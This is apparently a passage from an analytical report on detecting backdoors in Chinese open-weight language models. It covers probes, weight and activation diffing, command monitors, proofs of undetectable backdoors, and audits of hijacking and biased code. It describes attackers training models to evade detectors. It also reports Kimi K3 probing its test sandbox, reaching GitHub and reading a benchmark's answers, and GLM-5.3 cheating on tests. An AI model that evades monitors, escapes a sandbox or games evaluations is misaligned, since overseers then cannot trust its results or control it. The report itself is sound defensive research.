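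A probe can only react to a trigger that is in the input, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it beforehand. False alarms are a problem when triggers are rare. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts and the trigger appears once in 100,000, operators would see about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

An attacker could also train a model so that its activations look normal. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites an experiment in which models trained to disguise their activations got worse at writing database queries. Training a model to evade a probe may therefore make it less capable, though a well-funded attacker might accept that.

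In most of these studies, researchers add the backdoor late, by retraining a finished model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined harmless backdoors that developers had put in during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The triggers made models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters switch to French or German. Some of the components that responded to the triggers also handled ordinary French and German text. Someone searching for a component used only by the backdoor might therefore find nothing suspicious.

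### Comparing two models

If a clean version is available, a tester can subtract its weights from the suspect's and study what changed. Khilar planted backdoors in small models and looked for the trigger in this difference, without running the suspect at all. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the method computes

σ(*k*) = average size of Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)

Here Δ*W* is the change in a block of weights, and *x*(*k*) is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the clean model. A token that the model learned to detect during retraining should have a large σ. But some tokens have large values after any retraining, so the method also computes σ for several harmless retrained versions of the model. It then ranks tokens by how many standard deviations the suspect model's value lies above the harmless average.

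The method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens. But Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to keep σ low for the trigger. The method failed in every such test, and the backdoor still worked every time.

Pallakonda and colleagues used a cruder comparison, measuring how far retraining had moved the weights overall. The poisoned SilentCall agents had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original Qwen3 models as their benign twins had. To repeat this, a tester would have to train a benign twin with the suspect model's recipe, which the publisher could misstate.

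Comparing weights also becomes less reliable as models grow. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned model add-ons whose score fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The largest Chinese models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

Other methods compare activations instead of weights. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as French text or a security flaw. Training minimises ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λΣ|*f*|, where *a* is the list of activations, *â* is the reconstruction and *f* is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features at zero.

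A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models. It takes both models' activations on the same text, and each feature has two vectors, *d*ᴬ for rebuilding model A's activations and *d*ᴮ for model B's. The ratio ‖*d*ᴬ‖ / (‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖) is near 0.5 for a feature that both models use and near 1 for one that only model A uses. A researcher can read the texts that activate an unshared feature, then strengthen or weaken the feature to see how the model's answers change.

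Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapted the method to compare models with different designs, including a Qwen model and a Llama model. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, so the researchers reserved part of the dictionary for features specific to each model. In a simulation with known differences, this change recovered more of them but usually produced more false ones too. The method found politically slanted features in both Chinese and American models, but neither the simulation nor the model comparisons included a planted backdoor.

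A crosscoder needs a second model to compare with the suspect model, but the second model doesn't have to be a clean version of the first, so this is one of the few comparisons a tester could use on Alibaba's own release. However, a crosscoder can learn only from the text run through the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. If a secret phrase never appeared in that text, there would probably be no feature to find. Ordinary testing has the same limitation.

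In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested both approaches on a planted backdoor that made a 360-million-parameter model write unsafe database code when the year was 2024. An ordinary crosscoder almost completely failed to isolate the backdoor. An autoencoder trained on the difference between the retrained and original models' activations did much better. Its best feature activated on a quarter of the triggered prompts and on no others. No feature could have caught more than a quarter, because the threshold let each one activate on only 5% of all prompts, and 20% contained the trigger.

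But Kumar picked the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor wouldn't know which prompts did, and would have 30,720 features to examine in the larger dictionary. Finding the right feature also may not reveal how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning many of them off rarely stopped the behaviour.

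### Checking what an agent does

A monitor on an agent's commands is meant to stop a backdoor from doing damage without having to find it. Pallakonda and colleagues built one that doesn't need the model's weights or a clean version of the model. A small classifier rates how dangerous each command is, and a language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justified the most suspicious ones.

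On about 10,000 commands, the recommended version caught every hidden upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At that rate, false alarms would interrupt an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day about 17 times a day. The classifier alone also caught every upload, but wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate commands.

Every malicious command was the same upload, planted by the researchers, so perfect detection is weak evidence that other attacks would be caught. The classifier had not seen that upload in training, which is somewhat reassuring. The recommended version's language model was a small Qwen model from Alibaba. A user who distrusts Alibaba could use OpenAI's GPT-5-nano instead, which made fewer false alarms but took almost four times as long.

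Monitors trained to recognise normal behaviour may not work when the user changes models. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors on records of agents' timing, tool use and data flows. They were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on but 49.2% accurate on others, no better than chance. A detector trained on all six models and given the identity of the model being monitored reached 90.6%. Sanna simulated the attacks with poisoned instructions and compromised tools and did not test backdoors in the weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about a sabotaged checkpoint.

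Command monitors are still the most practical protection for an agent, because a backdoor that steals files has to issue a command. Like a sandbox, they do much less against a coding model that writes flawed programs, because the model's command is an ordinary request to save a file.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Better detection methods may not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, proves that some backdoors cannot be detected with any realistic amount of computing, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

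The paper's first result covers testers who can only send inputs to a model and see its answers. The attacker adds a check to the model that changes its answer when an input contains a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. A tester would have to forge a signature to find such an input. This works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, but someone who could look inside the model might notice the added check.

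The second result holds even when the tester can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple two-layer networks whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. An honest developer draws these numbers from a bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the classifier's answer on almost any input by changing that input slightly.

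"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. For every efficient test *D*, the difference

|Pr[*D* reports a backdoor in a sabotaged network] − Pr[*D* reports a backdoor in an honest one]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of the problem's size. In one version of the proof, a test that did better would also solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. Nobody has proved that belief.

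The second result does not carry over directly to Qwen or DeepSeek. Training changes all the layers of a language model, so there is no untouched random layer to hide the pattern in. The proof also relies on tiny numerical changes to the input, but a user can only replace one token with another. Finally, the attacker in the proof constructs the network's weights directly, while most backdoors in language model experiments come from training on poisoned examples.

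The last difference may help defenders. Khilar describes a 2026 paper in which Kaneko argues that if training can teach a model to recognise a trigger, someone with the weights can also reconstruct how it does so. But a developer can also edit the weights directly before publishing them. Khilar also cites 2026 papers that extend undetectable backdoors to image models, including some with the same basic design as language models, and to a class of deeper networks. For the deeper networks, even unlimited computing power would not help the tester.

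If someone extends these proofs to language models, outsiders who keep a published checkpoint for years would not necessarily become more likely to catch a saboteur. That would weaken one of the main arguments that open release deters developers from planting backdoors.

### How much a clean scan should change anyone's mind

A scan that finds a backdoor is much more informative than one that finds nothing, because other people can try the trigger themselves without trusting the scanner.

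How much a clean scan should reassure a tester depends on the kind of attacker the tester is worried about. If only one attacker in five used a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, and Microsoft's scanner missed every other kind, it would find fewer than one backdoor in five, and a clean result would barely lower the tester's suspicion. A careless impostor might well copy a published backdoor method, but a state-backed developer could test its backdoor against every public scanner before releasing the model.

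A clean scan is a good reason to choose one volunteer's compressed copy of Qwen over an unscanned one, but it doesn't by itself justify giving an agent passwords or letting it run commands unmonitored. The result applies only to the scanned checkpoint, so a user who retrains the model or downloads the next release needs a new scan.

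## What audits of Chinese models have found

Auditors have found weak defences in several Chinese models and political bias in the weights of some. None has reported a planted backdoor in a major release, but most were not looking for one. Government testers have mostly measured how easily outsiders can manipulate the models and, increasingly, how much the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

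### Weak defences

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1). It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally rather than through the company's API, so the faults it found are in the published files.

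In the hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. In one test, according to Ticong, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models.

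The jailbreak figures that Fedasiuk cites, 94% for DeepSeek and 8% for the American models, come from the same evaluation.

For someone who self-hosts, hijacking is a more serious weakness than poor refusals. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals anyway, but an outsider can try to hijack the owner's agent just by emailing it. If each attempt independently had a 37% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 99% (1 − 0.63¹⁰). At the American models' rate of 4%, it is still about a third, so agents built on those models need limits too.

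Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His claim goes well beyond the evaluation, which tested only one Chinese developer's models. A later assessment of another Chinese developer had quite different results.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. The hijacking test put each model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained an attacker's instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model and picked the most effective one for each combination of malicious task and place where the instructions were hidden. It then tried the selected attacks on new cases,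 and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

Developers can train against public attacks most easily, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is a fairly weak basis for ranking models.

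GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused any of ten agent tasks that asked for a software exploit without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

These results look far better than DeepSeek's, but they come from a different company and partly different tests. They show that a Chinese developer can release an open model that resists common attacks, though not that Chinese models in general have caught up. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models.

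CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' extra safeguards switched on, including filters that check requests on some dangerous subjects, because the public uses them that way. It tested the Chinese models without added safeguards, as a self-hoster would probably run them. Some of the remaining gap between the American and Chinese models may therefore come from filters that a self-hoster could add.

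The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI tested only the model's hacking ability and whether its safeguards hindered that hacking. The safeguards did not. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers had given K3 its initial access.

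The institutes first published these results on 23 July 2026, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights, so those first results cannot have come from the public download. A developer could in principle give evaluators one version and publish another, so assurance about the file on Hugging Face requires testing that file. The assessment included no results on agent hijacking.

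Other official tests in 2026 had a similar focus. CAISI's April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured only capability and cost. UK AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 for cyber skills. In October, Japan's AI safety institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

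### Cheating on tests

In August 2026 the American start-up Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had cheated on a cybersecurity test. The company ran the test in a sandbox built with Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, and expected the sandbox to prevent outside access. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) explains that a list of permitted addresses, meant for maintaining software packages, also let the model reach the code-sharing site GitHub. Kimi probed the network, found the opening, downloaded the benchmark's official files and read the solution.

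Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, took this as a sign that Kimi lacks internal guardrails that other models have. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) also quotes the UK institute, which called the company's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users have to configure Inspect themselves. Singer's inference is weak in any case because American models have done similar things, including the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Felony Bench, a website that counts such incidents, had recorded seven each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of Paganini's article.

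The episode was a failure of control, and a badly configured sandbox was half the cause. Nothing about the episode suggests a backdoor, since Frontier Security reported no hidden trigger for the behaviour and the model used the opening only to get a better score.

Kimi K3 does seem unusually focused on scores, though. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 runs on biology tasks in which the model constantly referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one. LatchBio had not noticed this in any other model. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports a related problem: the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 violated instructions during tests and reached some correct answers by cheating.

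This matters for audits because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, a tag indicating real use triggered the hidden behaviour. There is no evidence that Moonshot or Z.ai trained such a trigger into their models. Still, good behaviour on a benchmark is less reassuring when the model's reasoning repeatedly mentions how it will be graded.

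### Behaviour that depends on the subject

Censorship is relevant to backdoors because it shows that a model's weights can make it behave differently on particular subjects. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when prompted in Chinese and 7% in English. The prompt's language acted somewhat like a backdoor trigger, but any tester could find it by translating the prompts.

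Some of the censorship that people notice in Chinese chatbots comes from the online service. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to eight chatbots and models. Two of the eight were DeepSeek-R1 on the company's own website and DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding, and measured how far it lay from the other models' answers to the same question:

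δ(*q*, *M*) = average of cos-dist(*e*ᴹ, *e*ᴺ) over all the other models *N*

Here *e*ᴹ is the embedding of model *M*'s answer to question *q*, and cos-dist is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. A high average over all the questions means a model keeps answering differently from the rest. R1 on DeepSeek's website stood out clearly, but R1 on Amazon's servers did not. Neither stood out on 100 questions about American politics.

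Ticong, however, reports that CAISI found some bias in weights it ran itself. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. Both results can be right if the website adds filtering to a milder bias in the weights. They also involve different models and measures.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum then showed that training can easily move such behaviour into a model's weights. They retrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's website and from Anthropic's Claude. The larger the share from DeepSeek, the more the retrained model's answers on Chinese subjects deviated from those of other models. The effect was measurable after a single pass through the data.

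The best evidence from inside a Chinese model comes from Jiralerspong and Bricken, who used a crosscoder to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with the same Llama model. Among the features that only Qwen used, they found one connected with support for the Chinese government's positions. To check whether the feature actually caused anything, they steered the model, which means changing its activations while it writes:

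*a*′ = *a* + *αd*

Here *a* is the list of activations at one layer, *d* is the feature's vector and *α* is the steering strength. A positive *α* strengthens the feature, and a negative one weakens it.

Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced something like propaganda when the feature was strengthened and a more truthful answer when it was weakened. Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the test on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the answers. Strengthening the feature moved Qwen's answers towards the Chinese Communist Party's position and weakening it moved them away, while the answers stayed coherent. The same steering had almost no effect on Llama. When the researchers strengthened the feature during questions about other countries, Qwen began writing about the party unprompted, which suggests that the feature is specific to China rather than to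 propaganda in general.

Their second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a similar feature in the DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek made that model from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, so the feature may have come from Alibaba and should not count as a fully independent finding.

Strengthening a corresponding feature in Llama made it insist on American superiority. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether any of these features came from deliberate training or simply from the data. Either way, this is trained-in bias. On present evidence, the insecure code that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen got from some Chinese models also reflects trained-in bias.

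A more encouraging finding for people who want to detect sabotage was a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals over copyright. The researchers had expected the political features because of earlier research, but not this one, so the method can reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. It also produces a lot to sort through, since most of the features unique to one model made no meaningful difference to behaviour.

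### The search for planted backdoors

Private security companies have examined DeepSeek-R1 more directly than other Chinese models. Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, checked R1 as soon as it appeared on the site and found "no backdoors, remote code execution, or other vulnerabilities" in the published files. Its scanner checks a model's files for vulnerabilities and known security problems. This helps protect against ordinary malware, but it cannot show how the weights would respond to a secret phrase.

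HiddenLayer studied R1 in January 2025 (Martin, Stangl and colleagues, *DeepSh\*t*, 2025). It used automated red teaming, in which software attacks the model with hostile prompts; a tool called ShadowGenes, which traces a model's ancestry; and manual checks. The company advised against adopting R1 quickly, to give other security researchers time to examine it first.

Jason Martin's statement that his firm, HiddenLayer, found no country-specific backdoor is the clearest negative result for a major Chinese release, but testing with hostile prompts would reveal a trigger only by luck. ShadowGenes could not have found a backdoor either. It helps identify a model's design and ancestry, but a backdoor would be in the weights, which can differ between models that share both. HiddenLayer later used the approach to help organisations find copies of R1 that staff had deployed without approval.

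| Auditor | What it tested | Main method | Search for a hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | Downloaded weights of DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Benchmarks, hijacking, jailbreaks | None reported |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Downloaded, compressed weights of GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks, hijacking, jailbreaks | None among its benchmarks |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, at first before the weights were public | Hacking tasks | None reported |
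| Frontier Security, August 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cybersecurity benchmark | None reported |
| Protect AI, 2025 | Published files of DeepSeek-R1 | File scan | Cannot find triggers learned in training |
| Martin and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Hostile prompts, ancestry, manual checks | No country-specific backdoor, by Martin's account |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026 | Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model made from Qwen3 | Crosscoder and steering | Not a search for triggers, though it might reveal one present in the text used |

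None of these audits documented a planted backdoor, and the House committees did not report one in November 2026 either. The closest known case is still the text that Pliny the Liberator, an outsider, reportedly got into R1's training data.

The public record shows no backdoors mostly because few people have published a serious search for them. CAISI's security tests used messages an attacker would send, such as malicious requests and emails with hidden instructions, not the ordinary work that might trigger a backdoor aimed at a particular ministry. To illustrate with invented figures, if the initial estimated chance of a backdoor were 2% and the audits had a one in twenty chance of catching one, finding nothing would lower that estimate only to about 1.9%.

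A better search is possible, at least for simple backdoors. Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, needs only a model's weights, and CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers that summer. CAISI also has an official duty to assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, which seems to cover backdoors.

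## Do Chinese models write worse code for disfavoured users?

Some Chinese models probably do write worse code for disfavoured users, but the effect looks modest. The most often quoted figures, from the American companies CrowdStrike and Booz Allen, are weak evidence for it. Supporters of restrictions cite both companies' figures as signs of hostile intent, though neither company says it has shown any.

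### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and databases. The researchers paired each task with 121 versions of a one-sentence instruction. The plain version described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a customer, a place or group, or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's website or API cannot explain the results.

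A second language model graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the answers to check the grading model, which was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With the plain instruction, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16% for a Western open model, so R1's rate was not unusually high. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs per hundred.

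In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for Uyghurs, using a prompt full of sensitive terms. R1 built a working site with sign-up and password storage, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The code had severe flaws every time they repeated the request, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones.

R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some cases it wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, then declined in its final answer.

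CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity, and CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have added training to comply. R1 could have learned from this training to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and the association could have affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

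The first half of that explanation has some support. *R1dacted* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts that R1 tended to censor. V3 censored its answers in similar ways but significantly less often, so R1 probably acquired much of this behaviour in later training. The second half is more speculative, because models in the conditional misalignment experiments behaved badly after training on harmful examples such as insecure code, whereas DeepSeek would have been training R1 on political answers.

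The *Washington Post* reported some of CrowdStrike's figures two months before the company published its study. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the article, which offers two other innocent explanations. The training data may contain lower-quality code from regions such as Tibet, or R1 may infer by itself that a rebellious region should get bad code. The article also considers sabotage on government orders.

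Some readers drew much stronger conclusions than CrowdStrike did. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wrote that the study highlighted threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" (FDD (2025)). Uren quotes the Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who took the study as proof that the Chinese Communist Party would use any available tool against American security.

### How strong the Tibet result is

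Each variant produced 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). If the baseline also had 250 and all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375

The gap of 0.082 is then about 2.2 standard errors. If the Tibet wording made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence in a single planned comparison, but CrowdStrike had 120 variants to compare with the baseline, and three or four of them would show such a gap by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, it would need a gap of about 3.5 standard errors.

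Assuming the answers are independent could understate or overstate the uncertainty. Five answers to the same task are likely to resemble each other, so 250 answers probably contain less information than the formula assumes. But both variants used the same 50 tasks, so comparing them task by task would remove some of the noise.

The *Post*'s figures further weaken the Tibet result. Requests for industrial control systems that mentioned no place or group produced flawed code 22.8% of the time. If that figure comes from the same data, about half of the rise had nothing to do with Tibet, and the remaining 4.4 points are only about 1.1 standard errors.

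The largest rise was for the Islamic State, from 22.8% to 42.1%. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, but even if that left only 98 of the 250 answers, the difference would be about 3.4 standard errors. This is the strongest single figure CrowdStrike has released. Because Western governments also regard the Islamic State as an enemy, it suggests that R1 writes worse code for people its training data describes as bad, who are not necessarily China's opponents.

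Uren suspected that CrowdStrike had cherry-picked its worst results, since it published a rate for Tibetan control systems but not for Tibet in general. Pooling the results for all the Tibet variants would resolve this. The company's list contains 13 named organisations and 12 other contexts, one of them blank. Each of the 12 contexts can be combined with nine places or groups, one also blank, which gives 108 variants, or 121 with the 13 organisations. Tibet would therefore appear in 12 variants, with 3,000 answers in total.

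Comparing those with the 3,000 answers that mention no place or group would reduce the standard error to about one percentage point, so a four-point rise would be nearly four standard errors. It would also show whether R1 wrote worse code for all kinds of Tibetan customers or only in a few combinations. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, and it may have pooled its data to reach that conclusion. But it published no pooled rates or error bars, and did not say whether it had corrected for the number of comparisons.

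The grading model is another source of error. If it was equally unreliable on every variant, its mistakes would make the real gap look smaller. But it might also have scored code lower because a comment or page title mentioned Uyghurs, which would create a false gap. Removing such words before grading would prevent that.

### A failed replication

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result as part of a training programme for AI safety researchers. They ran two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control five times on each of 20 tasks, and had a language model grade the code on CrowdStrike's scale. They saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control, either on that scale or with a simpler yes-or-no grading of specific flaws.

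This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per condition, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach the usual 5% significance level only about 28% of the time. The test was even weaker in practice because the grader marked 85% of R1's code as vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for a rise. CrowdStrike's figures imply that the Tibet wording multiplied the odds of a flaw by about 1.6. From a baseline of 85%, that would raise the rate only to 90%, which the experiment would have detected about 20% of the time.

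Commenters first suspected that the tasks were too hard or the grader too strict, but one of them read R1's answers and agreed that most were insecure. Tasks of this kind often invite a particular mistake, which makes such a high rate less surprising. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of four leading American models on 200 tasks. Their code worked 83–95% of the time, but only 24–36% of answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw. A baseline rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks, so Kroiz and Singh's 85% doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's 19%.

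They also tried 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test that Meta developed with CrowdStrike, and used software to check the code for known insecure patterns. Again they found no noticeable difference. If each condition had 282 answers and a baseline near 19%, this test would have had about a 64% chance of detecting CrowdStrike's effect, which is better than the earlier test's chance. But automated pattern checks can overlook problems such as a missing login check, which was the main fault in the Uyghur website.

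Kroiz and Singh caution that their own approach may have caused their failure. They had no background in security, and CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method. Together, the two results leave the size of the effect in R1 very uncertain.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026 Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The firm compared the security of the code the models wrote for a US government user and for a neutral user. It also measured how often they refused mock US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China, such as building an app for Chinese whistleblowers to contact the FBI.

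| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusals of China-related US government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen states in its technical appendix that the models "did not generate backdoors", meaning hidden entrances in the programs they wrote. It found ordinary exploitable flaws in those programs, many of which standard security scanners missed. The experiment did not test the models' weights for backdoors.

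The company published no error bars, and it is impossible to tell from the percentages alone how much of each difference is due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two independent counts is roughly the square root of their sum. If Qwen's 130% increase means 23 flaws instead of 10, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. If it means 230 instead of 100, the gap is about seven. DeepSeek's 5% difference would be indistinguishable from chance in either case. Flaws also tend to cluster in the same programs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

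Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, about 30%. If the scored runs were spread evenly, each model would have about 200, or seven or eight for each of the 27 customer descriptions. Booz Allen attributes the missing runs to refusals. But even on the most sensitive tasks, the five models' refusal rates average only 35%, too low to explain why 70% of all runs are missing unless a large share of the runs went to MiniMax. Refusals can also distort the comparison, because the remaining code may come from easier or harder tasks than the ones a model refused.

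Booz Allen used some good controls. It included harmless customers, such as a restaurant and a football club, and kept the programming task the same while changing the customer. Its example for the main result is a request for an administrator's console, with or without a statement that the console is for a US government agency.

The longer user descriptions in the study were less well matched. The American user was a defence contractor who had to meet military security standards and took pride in "hardened" code, while the neutral user was just a senior software engineer. Booz Allen attributes the main result to both a short "trigger" and a "persona", so it is unclear which wording produced it. If the longer description did, Claude may have improved because the prompt asked for secure code. Qwen's result would be more troubling in that case, since its code got worse despite the same request.

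More importantly, the main result compares code written for an American agency with code written for no specified customer. A model might write more elaborate programs for any government, with more places for mistakes. The study also included a Chinese central government agency as a customer. Comparing the two agencies would be a fairer test of whether Qwen disfavours Americans, but the published percentages don't include that comparison.

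One American model is also too few to support a conclusion about countries. Claude may differ from Qwen because of its developer's methods rather than its country of origin. The Chinese models differed widely from one another, and Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. This is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's statement that Chinese models wrote less secure code in general.

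Booz Allen writes that every Chinese developer's model accepted tasks about Russia and refused the matching tasks about China "in all cases", but the refusal rates it reports for the Chinese models range from 8% to 80%. Booz Allen may mean that every model refused at least once, which would be a much weaker claim. The tasks are also not fully matched. Of the 20 prompts it lists, 11 concern China and nine concern Russia, and the whistleblower app and a messaging app for Uyghurs have no Russian counterpart.

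The refusals do show that the models apply Chinese political rules to American users. Kimi's reasoning, for instance, repeatedly noted that a group was banned in China. But Kimi's code got no worse for the US government, and MiniMax's code deteriorated much less than Qwen's even though MiniMax refused more. Political training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model write worse code.

### What outside experts made of it

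Lukasz Olejnik, of King's College London, told Fox News that the study's stronger claims were "not fully supported as presented" and that the evidence did not justify generalising to Chinese models as a class. He also thought the prompts were unnatural, because a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a model that they worked for the FBI.

Lennart Heim, formerly at the think tank RAND, found the study credible and its results unsurprising. In response to the complaint about prompts, he said that an agent reads whole folders of code, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns it. The user's identity could therefore reach the model even if nobody mentions it. But Heim thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had added these triggers on purpose. He suspected they were a side effect of political training and said the difference in security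 was probably not that large in practice.

Heim noted that models used online may be more prone to bias, so how Booz Allen accessed the models also matters. A representative told Fox News that the company used them online rather than downloading them, but its report lists both cloud APIs and locally hosted copies among the conditions tested. Separate results for the local copies would show whether Qwen's extra flaws come from its weights.

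### Later comparisons

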